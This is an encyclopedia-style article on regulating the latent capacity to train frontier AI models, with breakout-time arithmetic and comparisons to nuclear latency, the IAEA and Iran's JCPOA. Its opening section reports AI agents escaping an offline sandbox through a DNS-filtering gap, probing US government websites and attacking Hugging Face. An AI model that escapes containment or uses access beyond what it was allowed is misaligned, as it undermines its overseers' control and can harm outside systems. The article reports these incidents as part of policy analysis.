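# Regulating the Capacity to Train Frontier AI Models

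## What is latent capacity, and why regulate it?

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), latent capacity is the ability to train a frontier model soon after deciding to, whether or not any training is under way. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A state or company has latent capacity if it has enough specialised chips and the data, know-how and staff to use them. Most rules for frontier AI apply to a model or to the computation that produces it. Proposals to regulate latent capacity apply earlier, to the resources needed to train one. They range from mandatory reporting of large data centres to limits on how many chips any one actor may hold. Governments have tried very few of these proposals, so the debate relies heavily on calculations with assumed inputs and on comparisons with arms control.

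### The pause of September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models but kept everything it needed to resume. On September 20, during training, an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) was working on a search exercise that was supposed to use only an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It announced the decision on September 25. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that this was the company's second halt in three months and came hours after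 OpenAI disclosed other unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites.

*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reported that the pause covered only internal development and that ChatGPT and the paid interface for software developers ran as usual. The chips that serve customers therefore stayed busy. The summer's pause had also been partial. It followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the company suspended for two weeks one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote elsewhere that this "did not halt all research".

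Training resumed on October 1. Before then, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and barred internet access. The company made the restart public on October 23 in a statement that The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) summarised. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of 11 days, which fits a start on September 20. The wider pause began after that date and no later than September 25, so it lasted between six and eleven days.

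OpenAI itself decided to restart. It had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a statement Condon quoted, and it was to judge for itself whether it had met that condition. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They said they had not verified the company's fixes for those weaknesses.

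Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and OpenAI's main rival, took a comparable step on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the main training stage of its next flagship model from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), and Amodei said he would extend it if progress on safety and security disappointed him. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued. Both companies temporarily gave up a computation they could still perform.

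### Training runs, FLOP and chips

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, in a particular arrangement. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters bit by bit to improve its outputs. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. The longest stage is usually pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Running the finished model to answer users or do work is called inference.

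The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The speed of a chip or cluster is the number of operations it can perform each second, in FLOP/s. The units look alike but differ as litres differ from litres per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that appears in several rules, would take some 53,000 A100s ten weeks, and longer in practice, because real clusters fall short of their theoretical speed.

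Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing speed. For example, three chips that each run at a third of an H100's speed equal one H100e.

Training and inference can use much the same chips because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. In inference, data passes through the model once for each piece of output. In training, the software also calculates how far the output missed its target and passes a correction back through the parameters. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, since the model has to generate many attempts to be scored. However, training one large model requires the chips to exchange results constantly over fast connections, so a fleet spread across many sites for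 customers' convenience is less suitable for training than its H100e total implies.

### Breakout and the time to answer it

Breakout, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control, means using latent capacity to train a prohibited or undeclared model. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the dangerous model exists. Other parties need part of that time to assess the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out. The response window is the breakout time minus this delay, and the other parties must detect the breakout within that window to respond in time.

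Suppose, for illustration, that a breakout takes 90 days and a response takes 40. The response window is then 50 days, so if the other parties find out on day 30, they have 20 days to spare. Finding out on day 60 would be too late, even though the model would still be 30 days from completion.

Twenty-two days passed between OpenAI's restart in October and the public statement. The restart was not a breakout, because OpenAI was ending a pause it had imposed on itself and broke no rule. But under an agreement that relied on companies to announce their own runs, a similar delay would have used up nearly half of the 50 days.

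### Two kinds of threshold

A run threshold applies when the total FLOP used to train a model passes a set figure, while a capacity threshold applies when an actor holds more than a set amount of chips or FLOP/s, whatever it does with them. Heim and Koessler draw this distinction in a footnote, noting that a threshold on computing clusters concerns the mere possession of infrastructure. The rest of their argument is about run thresholds, which are also the focus of most writing on compute thresholds.

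A company might own 200,000 H100e and use all of them to answer customers' questions with a model it finished and declared last year. Under a run threshold, it would have nothing new to declare because it has no run under way or planned. Yet it could start one as soon as its managers chose to take chips away from customers. A capacity threshold of, say, 100,000 H100e would cover this company all year. A run threshold would cover a start-up that owns no chips and rents enough for a single large run, but a capacity threshold might miss it, depending on whether the rule counts rented chips as held.

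A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set both kinds of threshold. One was 10²⁶ FLOP for a model, and the other was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for a data centre (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). At full theoretical speed, a data centre that just met the second threshold could complete a training run that just met the first in a million seconds (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰), or a little under twelve days. In practice the run would take longer, perhaps two or three times as long, but still only weeks.

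### Arguments for regulating capacity

A run threshold depends on somebody declaring the run. Developers can do this in advance, because they know how large a big run will be. Heim and Koessler count it among the advantages of training compute that a developer can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of data, and that the expense gives companies every reason to estimate it well. They add that a cloud provider can check a customer's usage without seeing the model or the data. But no cloud provider can check a developer that owns its chips, and the largest developers increasingly control their own data centres. If such a developer declares a run late, or never, the regulator may have no other evidence of it. Chips and the buildings that house them exist before the run does, so a regulator who already knows where they are knows where to look for undeclared runs.

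A limit on runs can also give way quickly, because it constrains a decision, and people can reverse decisions in a day. Stopping a run is quick too. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under procedures OpenAI adopted in August, an alert is to reach staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot rule out a false alarm in another 30. A company that can halt a run within about an hour can stop and restart training as it chooses, and OpenAI expects to pause again. Capacity changes far more slowly. An actor that has given up its chips, or never acquired them, needs months or years to reverse that choice, and others can watch it doing so.

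This matters more if governments or competitors come to rely on one another's pauses. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November 2026 that their companies were discussing whether to stop training more advanced models. Neither company had announced a general halt. If one had, a competitor that slowed down in response would have been relying on a decision the first company could reverse at any time, while still holding its chips and perhaps more of them than before.

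Another argument is that a rule counting only pretraining FLOP could treat two models as equal when one is much more capable. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone. Fine-tuning typically used about 1 per cent as much compute, and up to about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model, so including it seemed to add complication but little accuracy. However, the same paper reports estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

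Caputo made this point in January 2025, when companies had begun to get large gains from "reasoning" models, which spend more computation on each answer. He argued that laws built around the scale of pretraining would miss such gains. His suggestion that pretraining might be running out of useful data has dated. In late 2026 UA.News still described pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a large language model, and Anthropic thought its next round of pretraining important enough to postpone. His legal argument holds up better, and the growth of reinforcement learning has probably strengthened it. By August 2026 OpenAI was treating its largest planned reinforcement learning run as something to hold back separately, which suggests that the 1 per cent figure no longer describes post-training at the frontier.

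A capacity threshold avoids the question of which operations to count, since pretraining, reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning all need chips. But Caputo lists both the data-centre trigger and the run trigger in the 2023 order as vulnerable to the same change, because he expected that many more companies would be able to reach the frontier by means other than scale. If that happens, capacity thresholds, like run thresholds, will miss the smaller companies. If the new methods also need large fleets of chips, and the biggest developers have been investing as if they will, counting chips will still be informative even though counting pretraining FLOP no longer is.

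### Arguments against

The most obvious objection is that large fleets of chips mostly do harmless work. Throughout its September pause, OpenAI kept using its chips to answer customers' ordinary questions, and a capacity threshold would still have applied to them. Some of the work also improves security. OpenAI used computing power to run agents that attacked its own defences. They found gaps in those defences and a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. A cap on chips tight enough to prevent a frontier run could also limit such testing. The size of that effect depends on how much compute safety work needs, which is not well known.

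A regulator also can't learn much about a company's intent from its capacity. A count of OpenAI's chips would have been about the same on September 19, during the pause, as on October 2, although the company's conduct differed between the two dates. Supporters of capacity rules can reply that they want a stable measure because intentions may change faster than anyone can observe them. That is a fair point, but a regulator still couldn't tell from the count alone whether a company was selling a chatbot or preparing a covert training run, and the two presumably deserve different treatment.

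Capacity is also a crude signal of risk. Heim and Koessler describe even training compute as a very crude proxy, because it is linked to risk through a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error on the training objective), lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, though much also depends on who uses the model and how well society can cope. Capacity adds another link to the chain, since chips become training compute only if someone decides to train with them. A test of what a finished model can do will therefore nearly always be better evidence of danger than a count of chips.

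Testing requires a model to test, but some of the hazard can arrive before the model is finished. OpenAI's agent, for example, reached the internet on September 20 in the middle of a training run. Anthropic made a similar point to Axios, according to Exame, when it said that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate its risks. But a capacity threshold probably would not have helped on September 20, because the fault lay in a network filter. Amodei has proposed, according to UA.News, that companies should have to assess the risks before each new training run. This addresses the problem more directly and requires no limit on chips, but it depends on the company telling someone that a run is coming, a weakness it shares with every rule that relies on declarations.

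Capacity thresholds also become outdated. Converting chips into H100e accounts for faster hardware but not for better algorithms, which let the same fleet train a stronger model each year. Regulators could lower the threshold to compensate, but each reduction would cover more actors whose work is harmless. Training-run thresholds have the same problem, which Heim and Koessler discuss at length without finding a simple solution.

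They do offer a principle for matching obligations to evidence, which is that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the requirements based on it should be. On this principle, capacity is a reasonable basis for registering large data centres, and perhaps for inspecting them, but a weak basis for caps or prohibitions. The case for those needs the additional premise that the response window is too short for a rule that applies only once a training run begins. Whether that is true depends largely on how long a breakout would take.

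## What does nuclear latency teach?

Diplomats worried about breakout times long before AI, because many countries could build a nuclear bomb but few have. Nuclear latency is a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's strategy in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats latency as a spectrum. It ranges from countries with uranium mines and a small research reactor to those with large enrichment plants, experts in the right explosives and suitable missiles, which analysts often call threshold states. Latency may be a by-product of a nuclear power industry, but a government that builds it up to keep the option of a bomb open is hedging.

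Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that had the capacity to build a bomb at some point between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of them went on to acquire one. Any system for controlling nuclear weapons therefore has to tolerate latency in many countries, most of which never acquire a bomb.

### A right to the technology, under inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its non-nuclear members to accept inspection and not acquire nuclear weapons, but it leaves latency legal. Article IV recognises their right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Governments have long disagreed over whether that right extends to enriching uranium, which can produce bomb material as well as reactor fuel. In practice, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium under inspection. A member may leave the treaty on three months'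 notice and keep the plants it has built.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration using material accounts, seals, cameras and visits. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the purpose of safeguards as verifying that states keep their promises and deterring violations through the risk of early detection.

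At first inspectors focused on what states had declared. In the early 1990s they discovered undeclared material and activities, most famously in Iraq, and in 1993 the agency began looking for ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol is voluntary, but states that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors wider access. The agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the state has both agreements in force.

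The International Atomic Energy Agency plans inspections around how much material a bomb would need and how long a state would need to make one from it. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These figures allow for manufacturing losses and are larger than the physical minimum.

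Conversion time is how long a state would take to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb, if it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA's traditional goals are to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same material in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

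These figures determine how often inspectors visit but do not limit what a state may own, and a state can lawfully accumulate many significant quantities. For most countries, then, the nuclear regime only registers and inspects capacity. Heim and Koessler's principle would support little more than that for a measure as crude as a chip count.

### The breakout sum for Iran

In 2015 Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) went further and agreed to limits on capacity itself in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time from weeks to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Breakout time here meant the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not the longer time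 needed to build it.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors less than 5 per cent, and bomb material about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning a uranium gas, uranium hexafluoride, so that the lighter uranium-235 separates from the heavier uranium-238. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Breakout time then follows from a division:

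breakout time in years = SWU needed for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

The Washington Institute, a think tank, estimated that enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes 5,000 SWU. US officials credited Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, and the deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them. At 1.0 SWU each, those centrifuges would need 5,000 ÷ 5,060, or 0.99 years, to do the work for one bomb. At 0.9 they would need 1.1 years, and at Tehran's own figure of 0.66, 1.5 years. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives estimates for other numbers of machines, which closely fit the same formula.

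| IR-1 centrifuges | Formula, at 1 SWU each | Wisconsin Project's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.7 months | 6.8 months |
| 6,104 (the limit on installed machines) | 9.8 months | 10 months |
| 5,060 (the limit on machines enriching) | 11.9 months | 1 year |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, so a state that already has a stock of enriched uranium has much less left to do than one starting from natural uranium. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If centrifuges remove 800 of the other atoms, the share of uranium-235 rises to 3.5 per cent (7 in 200). Removing another 188 raises it to 58 per cent (7 in 12), and removing 4 more raises it to 88 per cent (7 in 8).

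The standard formula for separative work gives about 1,500 SWU for one bomb if the centrifuges start from uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent and leave waste as rich as natural uranium. The 5,060 centrifuges the deal permitted could do that in under four months, but they would need roughly 1,300 kg of enriched gas. The deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. Before the deal, Iran had 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kg of enriched gas, some of it at nearly 20 per cent, and the US estimated its breakout time at "about two months". FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quoted that estimate to criticise breakout time as a measure. Extending breakout time to a year required caps on both centrifuges and enriched uranium. Even the permitted 300 kg would have saved Iran some work, so the close match between the simple formula and the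 official estimate is partly luck.

Iran also kept thousands of centrifuges in storage. Kuperman, a critic of the deal, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave them there during a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepted the point but replied that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines takes considerable time, and that the official estimate of a year depended partly on this delay. A limit on installed machines can therefore lengthen breakout even if the owner keeps the rest, as long as reinstalling them is slow and inspectors would notice.

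The sum left out the further steps of making a metal core, assembling a weapon and fitting it to a missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, these steps take several months or longer and are easier to hide than enrichment. A state is also highly unlikely, according to the appendix, to break out of the treaty for a single untested bomb, and more bombs would take more time. But the sum covered only declared plants, and US intelligence thought that if Iran did decide to build a weapon, it would more likely use secret ones. The caps slowed the route that inspectors could watch, and the deal relied on intelligence and wider inspection rights to detect the others.

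### Iran since the deal

The deal took effect in January 2016, and President Trump ended US participation in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and stopped the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). By March 2022 a US official put the breakout time at as little as one week. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was probably less than a week.

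Iran's uranium stock accounts for much of the fall in breakout time. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Enriching one bomb's worth from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 60 SWU if the leftover material stays at 20 per cent, and the 5,060 old centrifuges could have done that in five days. Iran also had better machines by then, and the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates two newer models at 3 to 5 SWU a year. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also spoke of as many as 10 bombs in an interview reported in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

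The estimated time to build a weapon changed much less. In 2015 US intelligence thought that the steps other than enrichment would take Iran a year, and in April 2022 a US official still said about a year. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said several months. Breakout time had fallen from a year to a week, but the time to a bomb had fallen by perhaps half, because enrichment was no longer the slowest step. An estimate of AI breakout time based only on chips could likewise be too short if data or staff take longer to acquire.

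US officials said that even if Iran fully returned to the nuclear deal's limits, its breakout time would be less than a year, because its engineers had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. Restoring a lapsed cap on machines therefore does not restore the original breakout time.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on June 22 (IAEA report, published in Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026), but nobody outside Iran has been able to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium since.

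The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of that month. In September 2025 it agreed on new procedures with Iran in Cairo. Iran stopped applying them after the United Nations reimposed sanctions, and declared them void in November. A second US and Israeli campaign began on February 28, 2026. In May, three sources told Reuters that US intelligence still estimated Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, the same estimate as after the 2025 strikes (*War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability*, 2026). In June the US and Iran signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, and Grossi expected his inspectors to return, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

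By late November inspectors had visited only the power plant at Bushehr. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Grossi reported on November 13 that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. This reflects missing information and, as Tabnak rightly pointed out, does not prove diversion. On November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

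Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They would probably have noticed a breakout at a declared plant within days, but with a breakout time of under a week, that would have left almost no time to respond. Iran almost certainly has less working equipment now, but other governments know much less about what remains, including the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that no inspector has ever seen the plant.

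### Whether latency deters or provokes

If latency brings states security or influence, they will resist giving it up, and a treaty that limits it will have to offer them something in return. The statistical evidence on whether it brings these benefits is mixed. Using their dataset, Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states are less likely to become targets in militarised disputes. In a 2017 study, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark looked at violent disputes with a different research design and found no significant relationship. They argue that latency mostly brings risks, including pressure from states that want to stop the programme. Both results are hard to interpret causally because only a few dozen countries have ever been latent, and they tend to be richer and better connected than the rest, which may affect how often others threaten them.

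Tristan Volpe has studied whether latency helps a state extract concessions. As *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* summarises his work, latency helps most in a "sweet spot" around the ability to produce bomb material. A state with less capability cannot credibly threaten to build the bomb, while one with much more can threaten easily but struggles to convince anyone that it will hold back if it gets what it wants. An AI developer that paused with a full fleet of chips would be in a similar position.

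Fuhrmann's theory is more favourable to latency. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* sets out three ways in which latency might deter an attacker: the latent state could respond by building weapons, it could build them and later use them, or the attacker could be unsure whether it already has them. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Fuhrmann expects deterrence to work when the state can produce bomb material, has a lot at stake, and has a programme that is not clearly for weapons.

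Iran arguably met all three conditions between 2023 and 2025 but still failed to deter Israel. In the first months of the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023, US officials held back from pressing Iran, partly for fear that it would expand its nuclear programme, but Israel did not hold back. In the spring of 2024 Iranian officials openly threatened to build a bomb if Israel crossed certain lines, and Israel crossed most of them. The threats then became rarer, and Iranian scientists quietly began research that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon. That research became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

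The study concludes that Iran became less secure over the period as its nuclear capability grew. This is one case, and other things were changing. By the end of 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and destroyed Iran's best air defences, so attacking Iran had become less risky as well as more attractive. Japan has been able to build a nuclear bomb for decades and has not been attacked for it. Capability alone seems a poor predictor of how other states react, and what they believe about a state's intentions also matters a lot.

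### Chips compared with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) has an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium. The paper's general argument for governing AI through compute is that chips are detectable, quantifiable and excludable (a supplier can refuse to provide them), and that few companies make them. Bomb-grade material has similar properties, which data and algorithms mostly lack.

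Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a set of institutions based on the nuclear comparison. An international agency would monitor how states regulate frontier AI, and only states that met its standards could import advanced chips. As in the NPT, states would get access to a useful technology in return for inspection. Belfield argues that the supply of chips is easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He also expects large runs to be detectable because of their size, estimating that the biggest run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100e and 5 gigawatts of power. He adds that all this depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous amounts of compute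 in one place.

Chips are probably more like centrifuges than uranium, though. A reactor uses up its fuel, but a chip that has spent a year running models for customers can still be used to train a new one. A chip's speed in FLOP/s corresponds to a centrifuge's capacity in SWU per year, the FLOP needed for a training run to the SWU needed for a bomb, and the finished model to the enriched uranium. Breakout time for chips can therefore be calculated in the same way as Iran's. An existing model is like Iran's stock of enriched uranium, because developers can train it further instead of starting from scratch. A cap on chips with no control over models might therefore lengthen breakout much less than the calculation suggests, just as Iran's breakout time with 5,060 centrifuges would have been less than four months if it had kept an ample stock.

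AI training is harder to inspect than nuclear activity. Nuclear material emits radiation, and enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can detect in samples from a plant's surfaces. A computation leaves no comparable trace outside the data centre's own records. Large data centres give off heat and draw a lot of electricity, which helps inspectors find them but does little to show whether the chips are training a model or serving one.

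Civil use is a problem in both fields. The Wisconsin Project estimates that producing a year's fuel for the single power station at Bushehr would take about 100,000 SWU, and a plant with that capacity could instead make material for 25 bombs a year. But a country that wants nuclear power can buy its fuel abroad, and civil enrichment normally stops below 5 per cent, so anything higher is a warning sign to inspectors. A training run has no equivalent level at which ordinary commercial work ends. Demand for chips is also far greater than demand for centrifuges, so a limit would affect many more people who have no interest in breaking out.

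AI also has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The 25 kg figure is a convention, but physicists understand bombs well enough to know that it is about right, and it does not change from year to year. Nobody knows how many FLOP would produce a dangerous model. Regulators could still choose a deliberately cautious figure, as the IAEA did, but they would have much weaker evidence for it and would have to keep revising it as the technology improved. The JCPOA dealt with hardware improvements by limiting Iran mostly to IR-1 centrifuges and restricting research on better ones, but similar limits on the semiconductor industry would be drastic.

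The most important difference may be that a finished AI model can be copied in hours at almost no cost, while each additional bomb needs another 5,000 SWU. The Arms Control Association argues that a state would be unlikely to break out for a single weapon, but this doesn't apply to AI, because one successful training run could yield as many copies as a state wants. A thief could also get the model without training one.

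Some arms control specialists doubt that the nuclear approach can be transferred to AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Volpe and Jane Vaynman place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and occupies a narrow niche, but military and civil AI are so closely integrated, and often so similar in function, that verifying a limit would require access to states' military and economic secrets. The editors report that the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI.

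Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI distinguishable from civil AI. Companies would join to gain government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. The cartel might help with weapons, but it would do little about latent capacity, because a member could comply fully and still have enough chips for a dangerous civil model. Their objection is also weaker against counting chips than against checking what the chips are doing, since a count reveals fewer secrets. Belfield's scheme starts with the count but eventually needs the checks too.

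### AI latency as a national goal

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, recommend that European countries acquire more latent capacity, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it should be contained. They think Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, and they cite an estimate that a fully independent European digital industry would take $300 billion and a decade to build. But if Europe only adopts foreign AI, it has nothing to fall back on when a supplier or foreign government cuts off access. They suggest "AI latency" as a cheaper form of insurance, following the example of Japan's nuclear industry. Europe would maintain the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, without building one now.

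Under the plan, willing countries, each with a capable national laboratory or company such as France's Mistral, would form a coalition. They would run a permanent programme to adapt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and to distil them by training smaller models on their outputs. They would share data sets and enough computing power for serious pretraining, train staff in every stage of building a model, and practise switching governments between suppliers. They would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, to avoid losing time arguing when one came.

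Ward-Jackson and McBride describe this as deterrence as well as resilience. This is plausible in a modest sense, because a supplier gains less from cutting off a customer who can replace the product. Iran attempted a quite different kind of deterrence. A European replacement would reduce the harm of a cut-off, whereas Iran threatened to build something its opponents would find intolerable, which gave them a reason to strike first.

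The proposal conflicts with a limit on capacity, however, because the chips, staff and rehearsed procedures that would let Europe quickly replace a lost supplier are also what a breakout would require. Neighbours and rivals would have to take Europe's word for the purpose, much as they do Japan's. The conflict may be manageable if the limit applies only near the frontier, since Europe's plan aims below the frontier and relies heavily on adapting existing models, which needs fewer chips than training new ones. A tight limit would rule out the shared pretraining capacity. It would probably also look unfair if the United States and China kept the largest fleets, a complaint non-nuclear states have long made about the five powers whose weapons the NPT recognises.

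Belfield proposes offering chips to states that might refuse to join, in return for compliance. That offer is worth most to a government that trusts its supplier to honour it. A government that fears being cut off has a reason to build up its own capacity before it signs, and making imports conditional on compliance could strengthen that fear.

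## How fast could existing chips yield a frontier model?

A division like the one for Iran's centrifuges gives the shortest time in which a fleet of chips could complete a training run:

time in seconds = FLOP the run requires ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Peak FLOP/s is the speed in the chip's specification, about 10¹⁵ for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a cluster achieves after losing time to faults and to moving data between chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁹, operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. With 500,000 chips at the same utilisation, it would take about 29 days.

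According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power in AI, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would match the one that produced xAI's Grok 4, the largest of known size. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 4 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. These figures are outsiders' estimates, and there are no such estimates for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

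The 2026 models probably took much more compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. If that trend continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If it is roughly right, 500,000 H100s would need about 290 days for such a run, though they could train a 2025 frontier model in a month. A fleet of 100,000 would need four years for the larger run.

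The other inputs are uncertain too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At those rates the 145-day run would take 165 to 386 days. But an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Berg and Ho assume that doubling in their calculation. A breakout time calculated this way could therefore be off by a factor of two or more in either direction.

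### The final run and the rest of the programme

Before the final training run, a developer tests designs at small scale, prepares and generates data, abandons runs that go badly and trains some models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated the share of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute that went on the final runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. It was 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The MiniMax figure relies heavily on a guess about one video model, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent.

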